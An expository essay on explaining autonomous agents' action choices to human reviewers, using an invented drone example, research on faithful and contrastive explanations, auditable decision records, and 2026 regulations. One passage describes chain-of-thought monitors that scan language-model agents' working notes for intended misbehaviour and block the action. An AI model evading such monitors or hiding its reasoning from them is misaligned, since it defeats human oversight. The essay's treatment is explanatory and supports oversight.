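# Explaining an autonomous agent's choice of action to a human reviewer

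## What an agent chooses and what counts as a reason

Action selection is an agent's choice of its next step from the actions available to it. The agent may be a warehouse robot that can stop, slow down or carry on, a trading program that can buy or wait, or a language-model agent, in which a large language model chooses commands, messages and calls to other software. A reviewer, usually an engineer, checks the choice before or after the agent carries it out. When a choice looks odd, the reviewer wants a reason for it. Researchers disagree about whether every choice should come with a reason, where a trustworthy reason could come from, and how much it helps the person who reads it.

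Much of the vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes courses of action from an explicit description of a task. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) gives the basic definitions. A state is a situation the agent can be in. A transition function takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the cost of reaching it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, and its cost is the total cost of those actions. A policy is a rule that maps every state to an action, so it still yields an action when events push the agent off its planned path. Programmers write some policies by hand and produce others through training. The planning model is the description the planner works from: the actions, their preconditions, effects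 and costs, and the goal.

These definitions assume each action has one known result. In practice an action can have several possible results, and actions are then usually ranked by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the worth of each possible result by its probability and adding the products.

The following example and its numbers are invented. An inspection drone is near a power-line tower, and its battery is low. It can inspect the tower now, recharge first and then inspect, or go home. A completed inspection is worth 10 points. Recharging delays the work, which subtracts 3 points, and a forced landing subtracts 100. The probability of a forced landing is 8% if the drone inspects now and 1% if it recharges first. Any forced landing happens after the inspection, so the drone still earns the full 10 points.

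| Option | Inspection | Delay | Forced-landing risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | +10 | 0 | 8% × 100 = −8 | +2 |
| Recharge first | +10 | −3 | 1% × 100 = −1 | +6 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drone recharges. The reviewer, who expected it to get on with the job, asks why it did not inspect now.

### One step in a sequence

Recharging loses the drone 3 points for delay and earns nothing by itself. It makes sense only because an inspection follows, and without one the drone would have done better to go home. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues from a 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, covers problems of this kind. It defines them as problems in which an agent makes a series of related decisions over time to reach a goal or achieve the best total reward or cost.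 Each decision may depend on earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states.

Early research on explainable AI dealt mostly with programs that have no next step, such as those that label photographs. One of its standard tools is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Researchers can also apply it to a learned policy. Baier and colleagues grant that it may reveal which features influenced the choice of an action, but it leaves out how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective and how the agent expects to handle the consequences. For the drone, attribution would presumably rank battery level highest. That would be correct but not very useful, since a low battery could equally be a reason to go home.

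The overview also separates three things a person might want explained: the sequence of decisions, the algorithm behind it, and the agent's model of the environment. The reviewer's question about the drone could be about any of them. The reviewer may have missed that an inspection comes next, doubt that the software really compares totals, or want to know where the 8% came from. An agent's actions can also differ from its plan. If a wind that the model left out forces the drone to turn back halfway, the reviewer has to understand the change of plan as well as the original plan.

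In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested the older tools on both kinds of problem. On an ordinary classification task, attribution methods ranked the features consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86. For language-model agents on two benchmarks, a language model read the log of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked which behavioural rules the agent had broken. Attribution could show which faults were associated with failure across many runs, but it could not reliably identify which rule the agent had broken in a particular run, whereas the marked logs could. One fault, losing track of the state of the task, was 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs as in successful ones. The result depends on the judgement of the model that marked the logs, and finding the step where a run went wrong does not explain what produced that step.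 Like the drone's reviewer, Chaduvula and colleagues end up asking why the agent chose this action at this point, given the alternatives available.

### Describing, justifying and explaining

"It flew to the dock and charged" describes what the drone did. "Recharging first was worth 6 points and inspecting now only 2" justifies it. "The planner worked out the three totals and returned the largest" gives the cause. People often confuse these three kinds of statement, partly because they agree closely when a system works as intended.

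The reasons that justify a choice may not be the ones that caused it. Suppose the manufacturer had added a firmware rule that sends the drone to the dock whenever its battery is below 40%, and this rule fired before the planner compared any options. The table would still justify recharging, but its totals would have played no part in the choice. A reviewer who mistakes the justification for the cause will expect the drone to inspect at once on a calm day when the risk is 2%, but the rule will still send it to the dock if its battery is below 40%.

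*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of what philosophy and psychology can offer the builders of explainable systems, makes the same distinction. A justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe the process that led to it. Philosophers make a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. But if ministers introduce it because they hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks, reducing obesity is still a reason for the tax, though not the one they acted on.

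An action can also have a cause but no justification. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so nothing favours the act, but his belief still explains it. Similarly, a drone with a full battery may go to recharge because its faulty gauge reads low. Recharging is pointless, and the correct explanation cites the gauge reading, not the battery's actual charge. The reviewer doesn't need to settle whether a machine has motives in the sense that Othello does, because the question of what caused its action has an answer either way.

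An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the choice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the program made the prediction. The judge cannot detect the problem by reading more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it.

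Showing that people do better work with an explanation doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with the right answers, but the highlights would not show how the system works. An explanation can also give a correct argument for an answer without being faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes faithfulness from giving true arguments for an answer, since a model can reach the same answer by another route, as the drone with the firmware rule does.

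Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation only approximates the process it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard, so they ask for a way to tell when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. Researchers have not agreed on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a collection of indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

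### The action the reviewer expected

The drone's reviewer asked why it recharged instead of inspecting now. The action the reviewer expected or would have preferred is the foil, and an answer to "why this action instead of that one?" is a contrastive explanation. Miller, who takes the word "foil" from the philosopher Peter Lipton, argues that people ask for contrastive explanations even when they don't state the foil. For example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

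"Because the tower needed inspecting" fails in the same way to explain the drone's choice to its reviewer, since both options end in an inspection. Against this foil, the explanation has to include the risk of a forced landing. If the reviewer had expected the drone to go home, that risk wouldn't explain the choice, because going home carries none. The explanation would then be that the inspection is worth 10 points, which outweighs the delay and the remaining risk.

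Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no foil because people also ask about plain facts, typically out of curiosity. In their view, answering such a question requires following an unbroken causal chain. Reviewers, though, usually ask because they expected a different action, which makes the answer easier to give, since explaining the difference between two actions takes less than listing everything that led to one of them. But a reviewer who types "why did you recharge?" has not told the system which other action they expected.

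In planning, a foil can be a complete plan or a fragment of one. The foil in "Why is there no inspection before the recharge?" is a fragment that stands for every plan with such an inspection. Chakraborti and colleagues also say the reply should let the questioner verify either that the planner would not have produced the foil or that the foil is no better than the plan it did produce.

### Four tests of an auditable reason

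An auditable reason is one specific enough for the reviewer to check it against the agent's data, model or code. It has to pass four tests:

1. It names the alternative that the agent did not take.
2. It names the factor that decided between the two.
3. It includes a change that would have reversed the choice.
4. Someone other than the agent can check it.

"The drone recharged to ensure a safe and efficient mission" fails all of them. A better answer would be "Recharging first scored +6 and inspecting now scored +2. The difference comes from the risk of a forced landing, which is 8% on the present battery and 1% after charging. If the present risk had been below 4%, the drone would have inspected immediately." The reviewer can confirm the threshold by hand, since at a 4% risk inspecting now is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as recharging.

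Asking for a deciding factor and for a change that would reverse the choice has precedent in law. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) reviewed what American law and custom expect from people who explain their decisions. They concluded that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output. The questions they derive from this include what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. For a drone, those cases might be two towers on the same afternoon.

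Calling one factor "the" deciding factor is a simplification, because the drone's choice would also have flipped if the penalty for a forced landing were less than about 43 points, or if the penalty for the delay were more than 7. Miller reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and select one or two causes from many, with some bias. For a reviewer, the most useful factor is probably the one most open to dispute. For example, an engineer who knows that the risk estimate came from an old battery will want to know that the choice depended on the 8% figure.

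Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, describes a framework that records most of this in a robot's log. In one simulated warehouse scene, the robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The log records the reason (a pedestrian at 1.5 metres, collision risk 0.70) and two conditions that would have changed the action. The robot would have slowed if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and continued if the collision risk had been below 0.2. Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decision cycles were "reconstructable", but a cycle counted as reconstructable if the log contained the action, the alternatives and a rationale, even a false one. No engineer tried to reconstruct the decisions from the log.

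The fourth test matters because a fluent system can produce a sentence with an alternative, a factor and a threshold in it, whatever the real cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation, or else passing it is not evidence for the explanation. The reviewer can check the drone's explanation by setting the present risk to 3% in a simulator, keeping everything else the same, and running the choice again. If the drone still recharges, the explanation was wrong, and the reviewer might look for another cause, such as the firmware rule.

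To reconstruct a choice after the event, the reviewer needs a decision record, meaning the stored inputs, options and outputs of that choice. Ordinary logs often lack the necessary detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log which shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can recover exactly what the agent did. The paper also proves that if a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from it whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the record holds.

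Records of an agent's decisions often omit the options it did not take. *Brain API* (2026) compares a purpose-built decision record with the log of a conventional checker, which receives one proposed action and admits or rejects it. Of six questions an auditor might ask, all six could be answered from the purpose-built record alone, but only two from the log alone. The record's designers also chose the questions, so its perfect score is unsurprising, and the log's failures are more informative. A checker that never receives the alternatives cannot report them, and an auditor cannot re-derive the choice from a verdict alone.

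Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, apply a stricter standard to trading agents. A reviewer should be able to reconstruct, from the records alone, a decision's inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. None of the studies they surveyed records all of these. Their example record, for a fictional share purchase, includes the agent's rationale, but this is the only field that rests on the agent's word, and they class it as a claim to test. Any stated reason, meaning a reason an agent gives in its own words, is likewise a claim to test.

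### Who is asking

The four tests suit an engineer, who has logs, code and some time. But engineers want to know different things. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the designer of the planning model from the designer of the algorithm. For the drone, the model designer would want to know whether 8% is the right figure, and the algorithm designer would want to know whether the search compared the options correctly. End users generally don't care about the search or its bugs. The person who schedules tower inspections mostly needs to know that this inspection will be late because of the battery.

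The choice may affect people who have no dealings with the system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that people who demand an explanation typically want to know whether and how certain factors entered the decision, such as race in a criminal prosecution. For a resident under the drone's flight path, the factor is danger to people on the ground. The answer might be that the 100 points for a forced landing account for the aircraft but not for anyone below it, which a comparison of +6 with +2 would not show.

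One document rarely serves all these people. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a short narrative for end users, backed by a structured step-by-step report that an auditor can compare with the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) likewise lists auditability and legibility as separate principles for managing the risks of agents.

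The aims can conflict. Miller notes that when an explanation is meant to win a person's trust, a more convincing account might sometimes work better than the true cause. With the scheduler, a convincing story about battery safety would probably do little harm, but giving the same story to the engineer would leave the firmware rule in place.

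## Whether to require reasons or rely on tests and records

The firmware rule in the drone example could go unnoticed for years. On most low-battery days it sends the drone to the dock, where the planner would have sent it anyway. An operator who wants to catch such faults could demand an auditable reason for every choice. Alternatively, the operator could treat the software as a sealed box, fly it in many conditions, count how often it acts well, and keep decision records in case something goes wrong. An operator can do both, so the dispute is mainly about what laws and customers should insist on. It matters because engineers cannot yet get a checkable reason out of every learned policy, and a strict requirement would keep some capable systems out of use. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the loss would often be small, since readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones.)

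### The case for requiring reasons

Good results can hide a fault. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in which researchers trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. Another program, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, where most of them did well. Sending them home could have killed them. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what else it had learned.

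Measuring accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim argue more generally that people need explanations when they have not managed to write down everything they want from a system. Nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, so nobody can test them all. If the drone's designers never thought about people under the flight path, their tests will not measure the danger to those people. But a reviewer who reads what the penalty for a forced landing covers may notice that it leaves them out.

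Reasons also help settle who is responsible. Suppose the drone comes down on a parked car. The fault might lie with the engineer who estimated the risk, the manufacturer that added the firmware rule, or the operator who launched with a low battery. Knowing which factor decided the choice narrows this down. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) argues that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, because accident investigators will need to find out what a robot did and why. Software agents raise the same problem. *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* (Compare the Cloud) reports that the policy council of the ACM, a society for computing professionals, has warned of gaps in accountability for agents that change files and send messages without step-by-step approval.

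The argument that has most influenced the law concerns the people affected by a decision. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes Catherine Taylor, whom the Red Cross rejected for a job because a background check had turned up a drugs charge. The charge belonged to another Catherine Taylor with the same birthday, and Taylor could dispute it because the rejection letter included the reason. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests. They can adapt to an institution's rules if they know them in advance, and they can point out the institution's mistakes if they know afterwards how it applied the rules.

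Campaigners and legislators make similar arguments. The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a wrong decision about credit, insurance or housing if they get no insight into it. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that opaque systems threaten the right to an effective remedy. The committee's evidence included AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

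Finally, a reason given before an action may allow someone to stop it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for language-model agents. Many such agents write working notes before they act, and a monitor that finds signs of intended misbehaviour in the notes can block the action or pass it to a person. In *Why human approval is not enough* (2026), the journalist Tim Sandle urges organisations to ask, before they add an approval step, whether the reviewer can understand why the agent reached its conclusion. An engineer who sees only a request to delete a folder, with yes and no buttons, has little basis for deciding. This argument applies only when there is time to read the reasons. A warehouse robot that detects a worker in its path has to stop before anyone could review them.

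### Whether people meet the same standard

The reasons people give for their choices are often wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then, by sleight of hand, gave them the other one. The participants missed most of the swaps and explained choices they had not made.

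In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues draw on evidence that human decisions are opaque. They suggest that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are and then hold software to a standard that no judge or official could meet. They still want machines to give the kind of reasons people give one another, in terms of beliefs and aims. But they think regulators should not demand an account of a program's inner workings, since judges are not asked to explain their brain activity. For the drone, a suitable reason would be "It expected an 8% chance of a forced landing and wanted to avoid one."

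But this sentence would be false if the firmware rule had fired, and an engineer who has to repair the drone needs to know about the rule. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*. They argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation, and apply their argument to automated transport.

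There are also practical reasons to ask more of machines than of people. A fault in the drone's software affects every drone that runs it, while an official's bad habit affects only that official's cases. An engineer can also rerun the drone's choice with one input changed, which nobody can do with a judge. The double-standard argument therefore works well against a demand for complete transparency, but it is much weaker against a demand for an auditable reason, because a machine can often supply one more easily than a person can.

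### Testing without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses examples like this to argue that clinical trials can show that a treatment works even when nobody understands why. Other treatments made sense in theory but failed in trials. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, verified accuracy matters more than an explanation. A hospital that chooses a readable program over a more accurate one will harm the patients whose illnesses the readable program misses.

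Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems need no explanation because the problem is so well studied, and the system so well validated in practice, that people trust its decisions even though it isn't perfect. They give aircraft collision avoidance as an example.

A defender of testing can answer the asthma case, which looks like a counterexample. The network accurately predicted how patients fare under normal hospital care, which is what its test data covered. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who can do without that care. A trial that sent some patients home would have revealed the problem, but at the expense of harm to patients with asthma. London's position allows for this kind of misuse, since he wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which tests have shown it to be reliable.

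An autonomous agent makes that limit hard to observe, because it meets situations its testers did not choose. Its worst failures may also be rare, and rare failures take more trials to measure than common ones. About 400 flights on a low battery would measure the drone's 8% risk to within three percentage points, with some 32 forced landings along the way. For a rare failure with probability *p* per flight, the chance of completing *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 0.05 after roughly 3/*p* flights, so the operator needs about that many flights without a failure to be 95% confident that the true probability is no higher than *p*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, and ruling out one above one in a million takes about three million.

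*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the manufacturer changed the software in the meantime, the earlier miles would be weaker evidence about the new version. Simulated driving is much quicker, but it is informative only to the extent that the simulator resembles the road.

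Accurate knowledge of the drone's policy helps with this arithmetic. An engineer who finds the 40% battery threshold in the firmware knows, without test flights, what the drone will do on any calm day when its battery is at 39%. Collecting reasons doesn't help by itself, because a sensible reason for Monday's choice is poor evidence about Tuesday's choice in a different wind.

### Whether reasons are the right tool

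In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified confidence in a result or protection against discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, they overlook other solutions. A bank that worries about discrimination, for example, can compare its approval rates for different groups and look for skews in its training data. It may well learn more that way than from an account of how its algorithm works.

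The complaint about vagueness is weaker against a demand for an auditable reason, because such a reason has to pass four specific tests. Some purposes also require a reason. Catherine Taylor needed to know what the company had got wrong about her. Learning that its background checks were 99.9% accurate, or that its errors fell evenly on all groups, would not have helped her.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins argues against general principles that AI must be explicable. One of his two objections is that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether a person or a machine made it. Nobody needs to know why a drone flew round a tower clockwise, and requiring a reason anyway would deprive people of useful, low-risk systems. This seems right, and it counts against requiring a reason for every choice.

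Robbins's other objection, the "catch" in his title, is that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. Anyone who knows that, he argues, could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This objection is less convincing, because recognising a bad reason takes much less knowledge than writing a good policy. A doctor who could not write down how dozens of symptoms and test results combine to predict death can still see that asthma is no reason to send a pneumonia patient home. An engineer can reject a choice that depended on a broken gauge without knowing the best response to every reading of a working gauge.

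A more practical objection is that an agent's own account may be worthless when it is most needed. Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that when a transaction is contested, people first want to know who authorised it, within what limits, and what happened. Neely recommends setting limits outside the model, and cites a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent had permission to process refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, but the surrounding software blocked a $40 one, regardless of the model's output. For agents that only draft summaries or book meetings, Neely thinks a chat log is enough.

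Such a limit is easy to test and doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. However, it stops only the actions that someone thought to forbid, and it doesn't show why the agent tried to pay $40. If the agent had misread the currency, it could have made the same error in hundreds of smaller refunds that went through.

### What testing can and cannot settle

Testing is better for answering questions about many choices, such as how often the drone damages itself or whether a lender refuses one group more than another. A reviewer could read a hundred sensible reasons and still not know the answer to either question. But a person cannot learn from testing why one decision went against them, because a system with an excellent average can be wrong in any particular case.

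Requiring reasons and running tests work best together for finding hidden faults, because a stated reason can suggest a fault that a test can then confirm or rule out. A tester who doesn't suspect a 40% rule has no particular cause to try a 39% battery on a calm day. A reviewer who reads "battery below 40%" as the reason for a trip to the dock knows to try that flight next.

Assigning responsibility depends more on records. They can show who set the risk estimate, which version of the firmware was running and who approved the launch, without an explanation from the agent. But to find out which of these affected the choice, an investigator has to rerun it with one of them changed, which in effect means working out a reason from the record. A hard limit is enough to stop a bad action in advance when people can say beforehand what must not happen. In other cases a reviewer has to judge the action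 on its merits, and experiments on reviewers are needed to find out whether a reason helps them do that.

These differences suggest a compromise, and American law already contains something like it. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues found that the law tends to require an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, there is some value in knowing whether it was a mistake, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. An operator who followed this pattern would record every choice and give reasons only for those that someone questions. This takes less work than explaining every choice, but the record must hold enough information to derive the reasons later.

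### What the rules ask for in late 2026

Existing rules mix three demands: a log of events, general information about the system, and a reason for a particular decision. The table covers two European Union laws (the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), a standard from the engineering association IEEE, a Canadian guideline for banks and insurers, and an Australian parliamentary recommendation.

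| Rule | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | A log | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | General information | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | None of the three, but the means for a person to oversee and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A reason for one decision | Applies on paper since August 2026 |
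| GDPR, Article 15 (ruling C-203/22) | A reason for one decision | In force |
| IEEE 7001 | General information, a log or a reason, depending on the level and the audience | Voluntary |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | General information and documentation for each model | Takes effect in May 2027 |
| Recommendation 22 (Australia) | None of the three, but a person or company to hold accountable | Not law |

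The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has delayed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

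Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation in use. This is much less than a decision record. The Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, so a provider could probably comply with a log that leaves out the options the system rejected.

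Article 13 covers general information. In the 2024 text, it requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any technical features that help explain the output, so a provider whose system has no such features would apparently have nothing to describe.

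Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. A reason for each choice could help with all of this, but the Article does not specifically require one.

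Many robots will come under these requirements indirectly, if at all. The amendment removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028, and these must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 to 14. Under aviation law, which covers drones, the Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components.

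Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives anyone a right to an explanation, and it would not cover the drone's trip to the dock. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

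Some decisions with serious effects do not qualify either. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* lists exclusions that include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. If such a component in a power grid cut off a household, the household could not use Article 86 to ask why. Where the right applies, "main elements" might well include the deciding factor, but the wording does not oblige the deployer to name the alternative or a change that would have reversed the decision. The duty also falls on the deployer, who may have bought the system and know little about how it works.

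It is also unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the amendment postponed the part containing Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the right until then.

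The GDPR offers a firmer basis for demanding a reason. Lawyers long disagreed about whether it contains a right to an explanation, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that it does. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

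The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

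Of all these rules, this ruling comes closest to requiring an auditable reason. The words "actually applied" call for a faithful explanation, and the Court's suggestion about different data resembles the test that a reason should name a change that would have reversed the choice. However, the ruling applies only when software uses personal data to make a decision about a person, without meaningful human involvement, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It would not cover an engineer's question about why a robot turned left.

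**IEEE 7001.** This standard was written for autonomous systems and is closer to the engineer's needs. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has separate scales, from 0 to 5, for audiences including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. On the scale for users, levels 1 and 2 call for general information. Level 1 is a manual with the general principles of operation and examples of expected behaviour, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, the user can ask the system why it just acted as it did. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation, and level 5 calls for continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

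A reviewer should still check such a system's answers in a simulator, because an explanation function can be wrong like any other software. The scale for accident investigators mostly concerns recorded data. Manufacturers and their customers decide which levels a system should reach, and nobody has to use the standard unless a contract or a law requires it.

Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), regulates models rather than individual decisions. Under its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, banks and insurers should set explainability requirements for their models. These may vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and potential impact on customers, and with other regulations. Reviewers who are independent of the developers then check whether the outputs are "appropriately explainable" for the intended use. Institutions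 must also keep an inventory of their models, which includes details such as each model's data sources, approved uses, known limitations and latest review, but not its individual decisions.

This is close to Robbins's recommendation that the need for explanation should depend on what is at stake. It also leaves room for London's approach. Institutions should consider alternative controls for "black box" and autonomous models, and OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any type of model. A bank could therefore use an opaque model if it tested and monitored the model closely enough to satisfy its own reviewers and OSFI.

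Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that a joint select committee of the Australian Parliament published its final report on AI on 24 November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Neely, Recommendation 22 proposes that when an agent carries out a task for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. Neely infers that businesses will need good records, since the agent itself can never be the defendant. That is sensible advice, but the recommendation as he describes it leaves businesses to decide what to record and whether their agents should give reasons.

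## Reasons computed from a planning model

Current and forthcoming rules do not specify how an operator could produce a reason that a reviewer can check. If an agent computes its actions from an explicit planning model, a program can derive the reason for an action from that model, and the reviewer can check the reason against it. Researchers in explainable planning take this position. Chakraborti and colleagues quote the organisers of a workshop on the subject, who consider model-based approaches arguably better suited to explanation than black-box learning.

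The simplest reasons of this kind show how an action leads to the goal. In a plan, the effects of one action often meet the preconditions of a later one, and a program can trace and report these links. If the drone's model allowed inspections only on a full battery, the program could report that the drone recharged to meet that requirement. But the model also allows inspections on a low battery, at a greater risk, so no chain of preconditions explains why the drone recharged. The reviewer needs a comparison with the plan they expected.

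Most reviewers do not need to see the planner's search steps, because anyone with the model can work out whether a plan reaches the goal and what it costs, however the planner found it. A reason computed from the model is therefore a justification. It is also faithful if the planner ranks plans by the model's costs and the agent carries out the top-ranked plan, but the firmware rule breaks the second condition.

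### Forcing the alternative into the plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer a reviewer's question by planning again. Their system works in five steps:

1. The reviewer selects an action in the plan and a type of question, such as "Why is this action before that one, rather than after it?"
2. A program turns the foil into a constraint and writes it into a copy of the planning model.
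3. The original planner solves the constrained problem.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan is valid under the original model.
5. The reviewer sees the two plans side by side, with their costs and differences highlighted, and can ask another question about either.

The program writes the constraint into the model, so the planner itself needs no changes. To force an action into the plan, the program adds to the goal a new fact that only this action can make true. To forbid an action, it creates a fact that is true at the start, that the goal requires, and that the action would make false. To replace an action at a particular moment, it simulates the plan up to that moment, carries out the reviewer's action instead, and plans again from the resulting state.

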